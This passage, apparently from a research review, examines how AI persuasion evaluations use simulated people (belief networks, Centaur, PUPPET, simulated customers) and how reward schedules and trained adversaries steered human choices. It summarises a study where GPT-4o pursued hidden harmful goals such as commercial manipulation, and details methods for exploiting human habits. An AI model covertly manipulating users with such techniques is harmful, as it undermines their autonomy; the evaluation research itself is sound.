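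The network target had the lowest error, but it beat the plain language model by only 0.0025, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Each target ran three conversations per person, which reduces the noise in the target's behaviour but doesn't add any people. The 76 people with a suitable match were spread over 16 groups with similar starting beliefs, an average of fewer than five per group. Moore and colleagues fairly describe the result as a pilot signal rather than a decisive separation.

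The human error of 0.1507 is the highest of the four, but a simulated target can get a lower error than a real person by varying too little, so a lower error doesn't show that it behaves more like a person. Suppose people with the same starting beliefs end up at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 equally often. A simulation that always ends at 0.5 has an average error of 0.2, while using one randomly chosen person to predict another gives an average error of 0.27. The paper doesn't report the error for a target that never changes its mind, which would be a useful comparison because about half of the people barely moved.

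### Two tests without human results

To measure for-against asymmetry, the researchers paired conversations about the same claim. The persuader supported the claim to a target who started out against it, and opposed it to a target who started equally far on the other side. The asymmetry is the average difference in how far the two targets moved. One language model went from 0.01 to 0.93 when the persuader argued that felons should regain the right to vote, but stayed at 0.99 when the persuader argued that they should not. A person might behave like that, but it looks more like the known tendency of some language models to accept liberal positions more easily than conservative ones.

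The network target's lower figure of 0.077 follows largely from its design. The formulas give equally strong arguments for and against a belief exactly opposite effects on its odds, and the language model that scores the arguments is instructed to ignore how popular each side is. This is a reasonable way to remove an unwanted bias, but lower asymmetry doesn't necessarily make the target more humanlike, because some claims have better arguments on one side. A target whose beliefs never changed would get the best possible asymmetry score, zero.

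In the last test, the persuader repeats a single sentence each turn, stating either that the claim is true or that it is false. The researchers measured how far the target moved, in either direction, and subtracted how far it moved in matching conversations with GPT-5. Both language models moved more in response to the repeated sentence than to GPT-5. In the worst published case, the plain language model initially gave the claim that a government has a right to censor the internet a score of 0.027. The score was 0.030 after a conversation with GPT-5 and 0.92 after the repeated sentence.

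The network target moved less in response to the repeated sentence than to GPT-5. Here too, the design makes the result likely, because under the instructions for scoring arguments, a bare assertion doesn't count as logic and a message without arguments should produce an empty list. The test confirms that these instructions work.

All the human conversations used GPT-5, not the repeating persuader, so there is no human figure to compare with −0.069. The sign is probably right, since I would be surprised if four repetitions of a sentence moved people more than four tailored arguments. The size is more doubtful. GPT-5 shifted the two groups in the social media conversations by an average of 0.23. If people ignored the repeated sentence, the human figure would be −0.23 or lower. For people to match the network target, the repeated sentence would have to move them by at least 0.16, about two-thirds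 of GPT-5's effect. This comparison is rough because it uses one claim, but it suggests that the difference in effect between good arguments and empty ones may be smaller for the network target than for people.

A small human trial could settle this. It would cause less concern than most persuasion experiments because the treatment is a single sentence that participants can already see on the screen.

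### Rankings that change with the simulated target

An evaluator often needs to know only which of several AI systems is the most persuasive. This seems easier than predicting how far each would move people, because a target that exaggerates every effect by the same factor would still give the right ranking. Moore and colleagues tested whether the ranking stays the same across simulated targets. They ran the repeating persuader and five language models from different companies against each target, with 405 conversations for each combination.

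The ranking of the six persuaders changed with the target. The repeating persuader came second with the plain language model, beat all five real competitors with the language model that had the related beliefs, and came last with the network. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also substantially less persuasive with the network than with the other two targets.

The persuaders' ranking depends on the target because the targets respond to different features of a message. The network target moves further when a message makes several separate arguments, provided they concern beliefs in its network and suit its temperament. It may hardly react to a good argument about something the network leaves out. A plain language model may raise objections to a detailed argument that it wouldn't raise to a bare assertion, which could explain why the repeating persuader did so well. The paper doesn't examine why Gemini's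 result changed. With the network target, an evaluator could look up which beliefs Gemini's messages addressed and what scores they received, to find out whether its arguments were weak or the network was missing a belief.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a ranking can also change when people replace an explicit model. In their game, a persuader reveals facts about three policy proposals to get a listener to choose a particular one. The listener is missing four of the nine facts. Hearing two of these leads the listener to choose the persuader's proposal, but a listener who hears all four chooses a different one. In the harder version, the persuader doesn't know what the listener knows or wants and has to ask.

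One listener was a program that always chose the best proposal according to its assigned preferences and the facts it had. Human persuaders succeeded with it 29% of the time, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, 6% of the time. When people played the listener with assigned preferences, human persuaders succeeded 34% of the time and o3 51%. o3's lead here was not statistically significant, but the large human advantage had disappeared. An evaluator using only the program would have concluded that o3 was a poor persuader.

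The program chose by a simple, fully written-down rule, so making a model explicit doesn't by itself make its rankings reliable. People often departed from such a rule even before any persuasion. In half of the 366 completed games with human listeners, the listener's first choice was not the best one for the assigned preferences. The researchers excluded those games, so the human results describe only listeners who started out choosing as the program would.

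Anyone who ranks AI systems with a simulated target can easily check the target by testing it with a persuader that only repeats the claim. This check would have shown that both language models were poor targets, and it is a sensible minimum requirement. But a target can pass and still rank capable persuaders in the wrong order. None of the five language models in the ranking talked to people in this study, so there is no evidence that the network target ranked them correctly. A company that releases the system that looks least persuasive in the simulation could be releasing the one that persuades people most.

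Using several targets helps identify doubtful cases. If two systems rank in the same order with every target, the result at least doesn't depend on a single model of the listener, although all the targets could share a mistake. Where the order changes, as it did for Gemini, the evaluator needs a trial with people. The shifts in the two groups of the social media conversations imply a standard deviation of at least 0.2. With that much variation, a trial would need about 250 people per system for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, or 5 points out of 100, between two systems. That is feasible for one disputed pair, but comparing all five models this way would take at least 1,250 people.

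An evaluator who uses a belief network as the target needs a new network for every new claim. Moore and colleagues say that this may be impractical at scale and that people may differ widely in which related beliefs matter to them. One person may think social media make people stupid because of attention spans, and another because of what happened to her nephew. An evaluator testing a chatbot on a few important claims could ask people for their reasons and build the networks from their answers. In ordinary conversations, the user chooses the subject, so the evaluator would need networks for subjects that nobody had anticipated.

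## Language models as stand-ins for people

Evaluators usually build simulated users from language models because a language model can respond on whatever subject comes up, whereas a belief network covers a single claim. Most prompt a general-purpose model to play a person or predict what one will do, but some first train the model on records of human behaviour. Either way, nobody writes down what the simulated person believes or how she changes her mind, so the main way to judge the model is to compare its output with what real people did.

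### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained on human behaviour. The researchers wrote out 160 psychology experiments in plain English, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. In a typical transcript, a participant picks one of two slot machines, learns how many points she has won, and picks again. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts. They left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters, 0.15% of its size, to raise the probability of the choices participants had made.

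They tested it on the tenth of participants whose data they had held back. The score is the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log p(choice the participant made)

Here N is the number of choices, and a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, specialised cognitive models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. In other words, Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gave Centaur's accuracy as up to 64%, but that is a different number, which comes from a single study of economic games.)

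The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialised cognitive models. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, researchers normally fit such a model to some of one participant's choices and test it on the rest. Here, each model had to predict the choices of participants it had not been fitted to. Centaur can adapt to a new participant because its prompt includes her earlier choices, while a cognitive model's settings, such as how fast people learn, stay fixed.

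Centaur also did well on some experiments outside its training data. It kept its lead when a familiar task had a new cover story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a slot-machine task had three options instead of two. On logic questions based on a law school admission test, it scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92 (lower is better), but random guessing would score 1.61 if the questions had five options, as those in the admission test do.

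Most of the training experiments concern learning, memory and choices between options, so a model's good score on them is weak evidence that it can predict how people respond to an argument.

### Predicting one choice and producing many

A model can predict each of a person's choices well and still behave nothing like her when it makes its own choices. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they swap after 50 rounds. If a player repeats her last choice in 90% of rounds, a rule that always gives repetition a 90% chance would score 0.33 on her choices, where lower is better, against 0.69 for a coin toss. This rule ignores the payouts, so if it played the game itself, its choices would not adjust when the machines swap.

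Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the slot-machine game better than Llama did, but when it played the game alone, it responded only weakly to the swap. In some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. Llama's play was closer to the reference pattern, but that pattern came from a simple learning program, so this part of the study doesn't directly compare Centaur with people.

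In the horizon task, people try the less familiar of two slot machines more often when they have many choices left, because they will have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues did not find this effect when Centaur played the task itself. Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same task, where Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. They counted the averages as equivalent if they differed by less than three points, which is about one standard deviation of the human scores, so the test was lenient. Centaur could also match people's average earnings without showing the pattern that the task was designed to reveal. However, Binz and colleagues also reported a human-like level of exploration, which is harder to reconcile with Namazova and colleagues' later result.

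Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model did on a card-sorting task outside its training data. When it did the sorting itself, it made substantially more errors than people did. Namazova and colleagues conclude that it isn't yet a reliable substitute for human participants, though they consider it a significant step towards predicting behaviour.

### What Centaur uses to make its predictions

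People fall into habits during a long experiment, such as repeating a key or alternating between two. Xie and Zhu (2025) argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from learning these habits. In their reanalysis, Centaur beat specialised models even when the prompt contained no task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices.

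Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took this further with the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They tried three changes to the prompt:

- They removed the instructions but kept the account of what happened in each round.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the character J.

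Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of them when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The result with the choices alone is strong evidence that Centaur exploits habits. The misleading instruction is a weaker test because the transcript that followed it still showed a real participant pressing other keys. Anyone predicting her next choice should have concluded that she was ignoring the instruction. An instruction given before she had made any choices would have been more informative. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the original prompt than with any of the altered ones, so it uses some information about the task.

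Live Science asked Centaur's creators about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no reply by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told the site that the findings don't refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof. That seems about right. A stand-in that relies on habits will do well as long as people behave as they did before, but an influence test examines what they do when a chatbot gives them a reason to change.

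*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) argues more broadly that nobody had severely tested Centaur on the effects that matter to psychological theory, that it lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and that successful prediction is not explanation in any case. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics' examples of the missing limits include recalling far more digits than people can and responding with superhuman reaction times.

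An evaluator can do without an explanation if the predictions are good enough. The lack of human memory limits is a more practical concern. Real users forget parts of a long conversation, whereas a simulated user with perfect recall would notice every contradiction in it and could weigh an argument from an hour ago as if it had just been made.

Language models can also match human choices without Centaur's special training. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one well-known learning task and found that they fit human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. The researchers take this as a warning against inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like output.

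### Predicting how far a conversation moves people

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of influence directly in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, using a dataset called PUPPET. In the main study, 1,035 people from the US and the UK chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden goal, which was either harmful, such as serving a company's commercial interests, or meant to help the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, such as that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial.

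The researchers first ran existing methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion on the transcripts. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief shift. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of only 0.14. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar result when they counted manipulative cues. A detector can still help find conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly, whether or not it influenced the user.

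Shen and colleagues then gave four language models each transcript, the statement and the participant's first rating, and asked them for the second rating. They repeated the test with the participant's demographic details and personality scores added.

| Predictor | Correlation with actual shift | Average error, in points | Average error with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
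| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 15.3 |
| Assuming nobody changes | None | About 15.7 | About 15.7 |

The last row follows from the average size of the actual shifts, about 15.7 points. Without profiles, only GPT-4o was clearly more accurate than assuming that nobody's rating changes. The root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 20 to 22 points, while the standard deviation of the actual shifts was about 22. The correlations show that the language models partly predicted whose ratings had shifted and in which direction, but were much worse at predicting how far.

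Profiles changed the correlations for three of the four models by less than 0.01 and raised DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.42. These small changes are a little surprising, but a person's first rating and what she says during the conversation may already contain much of what her background would show about how open she is to an argument.

Averaging over people largely cancels out a model's errors about individuals, but not a consistent bias. GPT-4o underestimated the average change by 1.3 points and Llama overestimated it by 2.8. These biases are small, and a bias that was the same for two chatbots would cancel out when an evaluator compared their average effects. But Llama overestimated the change more when the chatbot's goal was harmful, so an evaluator relying on it would have exaggerated how much more influential the harmful chatbots were.

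The predictors could also read the participants' own replies in the transcripts, an advantage that a complete stand-in lacks. A reply such as "good point, I hadn't thought of that" is a strong hint. PUPPET therefore tests whether a language model can replace the final questionnaire, but an evaluator would still need people to have the conversations.

### Simulating a change of mind

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, July 2026) removed that advantage. In the study, 391 people in the UK used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, they read three Reddit comments and rated their agreement again. Six language models then simulated each participant individually, using the same comments and the participant's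 first rating, familiarity with the topic, and demographic and personality data.

When given the first ratings, five of the six models had no statistically significant bias in their average final rating, but their errors about individuals ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5 Mini had the second-largest individual error but the smallest average bias of all six models, because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

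Agreement on the average can also hide other errors. Half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form. People's support for basic income fell by similar amounts under the two wordings, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Among people simulated by Gemini 3 Flash, it fell by 0.54 points under one wording and 0.05 under the other. Those two figures average about 0.3, not far from the human result, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would miss that the simulated people were reacting to the wording.

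The simulated participants changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and most of the models gave too many of them neutral ratings. When the models predicted the first ratings from the profiles, all six got the distribution wrong, and their final ratings then differed significantly from the human ones. Removing the demographic and personality data had no consistent effect on accuracy. These results suggest that a simple way to improve such a simulation could be to ask real people for their starting opinions and use those.

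Errors can also build up over the rounds of a longer simulation, even one that began with real opinions. Pohl and colleagues call this risk "simulation drift".

Participants and models also ranked the comments by how convincing they were. For each of the six models, the average rank correlation between participants and their simulations was within 0.04 of zero. This is a poor result, but people disagreed strongly with one another about the comments, so even an excellent simulation might not have scored very high.

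People are also less swayed than simulated people when the only pressure comes from others' opinions. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used 12 language models to simulate 341 people. Each person had rated a political statement, seen other people's ratings, and had a chance to revise their own. Among the real people, the correlation between distance from the group and change of opinion was about 0.32. It was higher in the simulations for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. Individual changes in the simulations correlated only weakly with those of the real people.

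Both experiments asked people to fill in scales. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026) instead used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

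The language models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their Cohen's kappa scores were 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about 33% of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%, while the true figure was 50%.

The forum's labels are imperfect because a poster may not have read every reply, or may have changed her mind without saying so. This limits how well any judge could do, but label noise alone wouldn't explain why the language models responded to different features of the replies than people did. People were more likely to accept replies with ideas missing from their original post, while the language models preferred replies that stayed close to it. The language models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.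 An evaluator using them could therefore overlook an emotionally manipulative chatbot and worry too much about one that cites its credentials.

The eight models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so agreement among several simulated users is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Simulated customers

Many evaluations involve no attempt at persuasion. For example, a simulated customer asks a company's AI agent to change a flight or return a lamp, and the evaluator checks whether the agent succeeds. These tests still matter for influence because they show whether simulated users behave like people in ordinary conversation.

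*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people in March 2026. The simulators and the people worked with the same AI agent on tasks from the same set of 165 airline and shop problems, taken from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% of its messages contained polite phrases, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators tended to give every order number at the start, whereas a real customer might say only that she needs help with a return.

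Zhou and colleagues measured how closely each simulator resembled people by averaging six scores, which covered style, information given, clarification, reactions to errors, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Style accounts for about two-fifths of that gap, and DeepSeek's ratings of the agent account for nearly a quarter. Its score on task outcomes was close to the human level. It may therefore be good enough for estimating how often an agent completes a booking but poor for finding out whether customers liked the experience.

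The usual alternative to asking users is to check automatically whether the company's database ends up in the correct state, but this cannot replace their opinions either. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had asked in January whether simulators represent some people better than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, they recruited participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the τ-bench shopping tasks. They grouped the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer, then measured the calibration error:

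error = Σ wᵢ × |success with people at level i − success with simulated users at level i|

where wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
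| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, especially those aged 35 to 54, with an error of 21.6 points. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points for both African American Vernacular English speakers and Indian participants. The agent's success rate fell to 33% for African American Vernacular English speakers over 55, though there were only 22 people in that group, while it stayed at 52% for Standard American English speakers of the same age.

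The differences between countries are less certain. Each country's group had about 27 attempts per level of difficulty, so even a perfect simulation would have shown an error of around five points by chance. Some of the error for every group also comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They called a task hardest if the agent failed all five trial runs, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five about a third of the time. The agent would then do better than zero on such tasks with people. All groups did the same 18 tasks, so this doesn't explain why the error was so much larger for one dialect than for another.

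The researchers picked three tasks from each level of difficulty, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With Standard American English speakers it was 50.6%. Judged only by the overall rate, the simulator would have looked excellent for this group, but its success rates at the individual levels were off by nearly 12 points on average.

The choice of simulator also affects the result. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Sonnet 4.5. A company could mistake that difference for an improvement in its agent.

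Better prompts can reduce some of these problems but may create others. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the calibration error for some badly simulated groups by telling the simulated customers to be less polite. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini a prompt based on their findings about real customers, some of its behaviour became more human-like, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. An AI agent tested only on unusually patient simulated customers may do badly with real ones, and the risk is greater if a developer also trains it on the simulated ones.

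More capable language models may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, general ability did not reliably predict how well a model simulates users. Pohl and colleagues found that larger models usually made smaller errors within a model family, but the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well as the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6. All the models in these comparisons are older than the best ones of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

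### Combining the two kinds of stand-in

An evaluator who wants to test open conversation has little choice but to use a language model to simulate the user. A user may start with a question about her tax return and end up talking about her divorce, and no existing explicit model can handle that change of subject. A language model can also reply plausibly to an argument nobody anticipated.

With an explicit model, the evaluator can make the simulated user more distrustful without changing anything else. But telling a language model to be distrustful may also change its tone, its starting opinion and how much it says. Even a change that ought to be harmless can have an effect. When Chen and colleagues asked the language models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, all eight became harder to persuade. The prompt has no setting for how easily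 the simulated person changes her mind, so the evaluator can't hold that constant.

In the belief network for simulating persuasion, language models read and write the messages, and explicit formulas update the beliefs. Researchers can also use a language model to find what an explicit model misses. Binz and colleagues did this for an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, proposed that people picked the product with more positive ratings and broke ties by following the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues scored this rule and Centaur by the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits the data and adds a penalty for complexity. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so Centaur fitted much better.

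The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score improved to 71.7. The new model fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and anyone can read how it works.

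Researchers could try the same method on the PUPPET conversations. They would look for belief shifts that GPT-4o predicted and a Bayesian model missed, then work out what those conversations have in common. If the missed shifts mostly followed flattery or emotional appeals, for example, researchers would know which of the Bayesian model's assumptions to change first.

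## Experiments that used a model of people to steer their choices

Researchers can test a model of people by using it to design an intervention and then trying the intervention on new people. This is a harder test than predicting recorded behaviour, and the hardest grade of predictive validity, because the design relies on the model's predictions of what people would do in situations that nobody has observed. If those predictions are wrong, the intervention will change people's choices less than predicted, or not at all.

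### A competition to bias an even choice

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to test whether quantitative models of choice would steer people better than the qualitative principles that behavioural economists use to design nudges. It calls the model-based approach choice engineering and the qualitative one choice architecture.

Each participant makes 100 choices between two options on a screen and tries to collect as many one-cent rewards as possible. After each choice, she learns whether her option paid, but not whether the other would have. The competitors try to make her choose a target option as often as they can. They must place a reward on each option in exactly 25 of the 100 trials, and a trial may have a reward on both options, one or neither. A participant with no preference chooses the target 50% of the time.

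Competitors could enter a static schedule, which fixes every reward in advance, or a dynamic schedule, in which a program assigns the next rewards based on the participant's choices so far. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules.

Because the totals are equal, only the timing of the rewards can influence her. An obvious plan is to put the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end, so that the target makes a good first impression. A subtler plan is to place a reward on the other option when she is unlikely to choose it. The reward counts towards the required 25, but she probably won't find it. To do this well, a designer needs to know how likely she is to choose each option at each moment, which a model can estimate.

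### Q-learning and CATIE

Q-learning is a standard model of learning from rewards. The learner keeps a value Q for each option. After choosing option a and receiving r, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, she updates that option's value:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what she got and what she expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this error she corrects. She then chooses between the options by applying the softmax rule to the resulting values.

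Suppose α is 0.2, the softmax parameter β is 3 and both values start at zero. Three rewards in a row raise the target's value to 0.2, 0.36 and then 0.49. She now chooses the target 81% of the time, so she has a 19% chance of finding a reward that the designer places on the other option.

CATIE, a model by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev, gives people more varied habits. According to AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, a press release about the competition's results, the name stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration:

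- **Contingent average:** the person thinks back to moments that followed the same recent run of outcomes, and picks the option that paid best on average after them.
- **Trend:** she sometimes responds to whether payoffs have been rising or falling.
- **Inertia:** she sometimes just repeats her last choice.
- **Exploration:** she occasionally tries an option whatever its record, and surprising results make her more likely to change.

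The two models make different predictions when rewards follow a pattern. Suppose the target gives a reward on every second choice. With α at 0.2, a Q-learner who keeps choosing it will value it at about 0.56 after each reward and 0.44 after each miss, so she is most tempted to leave just before the next reward. Someone who uses contingent averages will notice that a reward follows every miss and will keep choosing the target.

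People react to rewards in more complicated ways than simple Q-learning suggests. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), the paper that introduced CATIE, examined what people did after a rare win from a risky option. They were fairly likely to choose the option again on the next trial and least likely to on the one after. The rate then rose for about 15 trials before falling again.

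Dan and Loewenstein designed schedules for a simulated Q-learner to show how much the choice of model matters. The figures are the share of trials on which the learner chose the target.

| Basis of the schedule | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, the right model | 64% | 70% |
| CATIE, the wrong model | 53% | 52% |
| No model, target's rewards first | 55% | Not applicable |

The wrong model did slightly worse than the first-impression plan, which uses no model at all.

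### What the schedules did to people

The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person one schedule. They assigned more people to schedules that were doing well. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. The winning schedule used CATIE and, according to AlphaGalileo, significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

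However, the program that produced the largest bias in the competition was not based on a quantitative model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe this program, their dynamic entry RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Its 262 participants chose the target 69.8% of the time.

RaCaS starts by rewarding every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth, before shortening the gaps again. The pattern stops if the participant tries the other option, and resumes only when she commits to the target again. The program places the other option's rewards on trials where the target is also due to give a reward, so a participant who is following the pattern has good reason not to try the other option. It leaves any of the other option's remaining rewards until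 the end.

The reported margins between RaCaS and the best static schedule imply that the static schedule reached about 65%. The RaCaS team had also entered static schedules based on intuition. *Behind RaCaS*, on Springer Nature Communities, puts the best of these at roughly 64%, not significantly different from the static winner. CATIE therefore led the best intuitive schedule by only about one percentage point. The press release's claim of a significant advantage may still be true if the comparison is with the intuitive static entries as a group.

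RaCaS's lead of about five points doesn't show that intuition beats modelling either, because a dynamic program, unlike a static schedule, can react to each participant. In the simulation with the Q-learner, a designer who had the right model scored six points higher with a dynamic program than with a static schedule.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that people value regularity for itself, and that models based only on reward learning may be incomplete. This is a fair criticism of Q-learning, but less clearly of CATIE, in which people also look for patterns, though only to find rewards. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that a sense of control or a dislike of uncertainty could also have produced the result.

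Following the pattern slightly reduced participants' rewards. RaCaS participants collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

### Why steering and fit can rank models differently

Psychologists usually rank models by how well they fit recorded choices. Dan and Loewenstein object that this requires a penalty for complexity, which nobody knows quite how to set, and that the recorded choices usually come from a narrow range of conditions. Ranking models by how well they can be used to steer people gives complicated models no unfair advantage, and it tests each model's predictions on a schedule chosen with the help of that model.

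A model can fit people's choices well and still be useless for steering them. For example, the rule that people mostly repeat their last choice gives a designer no reason to prefer one reward schedule to another. If a poorly fitting model's estimates of every schedule's bias are off by the same factor, a designer can still use it to find the best schedule.

Fit can also mislead researchers about which model is correct. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) generated choices from known models and then tried to identify those models from the choices. In a small pilot with ten simulated participants per setting, the model that best fit held-out choices was not always the one that had generated them.

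CATIE, at least, did well at both predicting and steering people's choices. Before the steering competition, it had outperformed the leading models on data from a 2010 prediction tournament.

Steering has its own weakness as a way to rank models, because the result also depends on the designer. A team with a mediocre model could beat a team with a better one by searching the possible schedules more effectively. A winning schedule also tests the model mainly on that schedule, so it provides little evidence of whether the model would predict behaviour under others. An evaluator choosing a model to stand in for people should want evidence both that it can steer choices and that it predicts behaviour under other schedules.

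### A network trained to imitate people

Teams in the competition had to decide what a person is like before they could design anything. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, left that to a recurrent neural network, a network that keeps a running memory of what has happened so far. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained the network to predict people's next choice, using records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions.
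2. They froze the network and trained a second program, the adversary, to steer it towards a chosen behaviour. This took many thousands of simulated games, far too many to play with people.
3. They tried the trained adversary on new people.

One of the tasks was the competition's choice between two options, with the same limit of 25 rewards per option. The network learned from 484 people. The adversary got the network to choose the target 76.4% of the time, and 157 new people to choose it 70% of the time. Measured from the 50% baseline, its effect on people was about three-quarters of its effect on the network (20 points compared with 26.4).

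Some of the loss may come from differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who took the test, as Dezfouli and colleagues suggest. The network probably also modeled people less accurately than a network can model a simple program. When the researchers trained a network on 1,000 simulated Q-learners, the adversary achieved 73.8% against the network and almost the same, 73.4%, against the Q-learners themselves.

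The adversary's result with people is practically the same as RaCaS's 69.8%. The two experiments used separate samples but the same task, rewards and participant marketplace. A learned model and a well-chosen psychological idea therefore worked about equally well when both could react to the participant. The RaCaS team got its idea by watching colleagues play and noticing that they liked to feel they had worked out the logic. Dezfouli and colleagues needed no such insight, and could apply the same procedure to other tasks.

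In simulations, the adversary put rewards on the non-target option when the network was unlikely to choose it, much as a human designer would. It also exploited more specific habits. For example, one simulated participant tended to return to the target after trying the non-target option and getting no reward, so the adversary put a reward on the non-target option immediately after each such try.

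Dezfouli and colleagues also tested each adversary on the other's target. The adversary trained against the network that imitated people achieved 76.4% on that network, while the one trained against Q-learners achieved only 58.1% on it. The adversary trained against the imitating network achieved 55.2% against a Q-learner. Most of an adversary's effectiveness therefore depended on having the right model of its target.

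In another task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common ones (90% of the total) but not for the rare ones. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it had no information about how a participant was doing. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes. The 139 people who got this order made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made when the order was random. The analysis excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so this result applies only to fairly attentive people.

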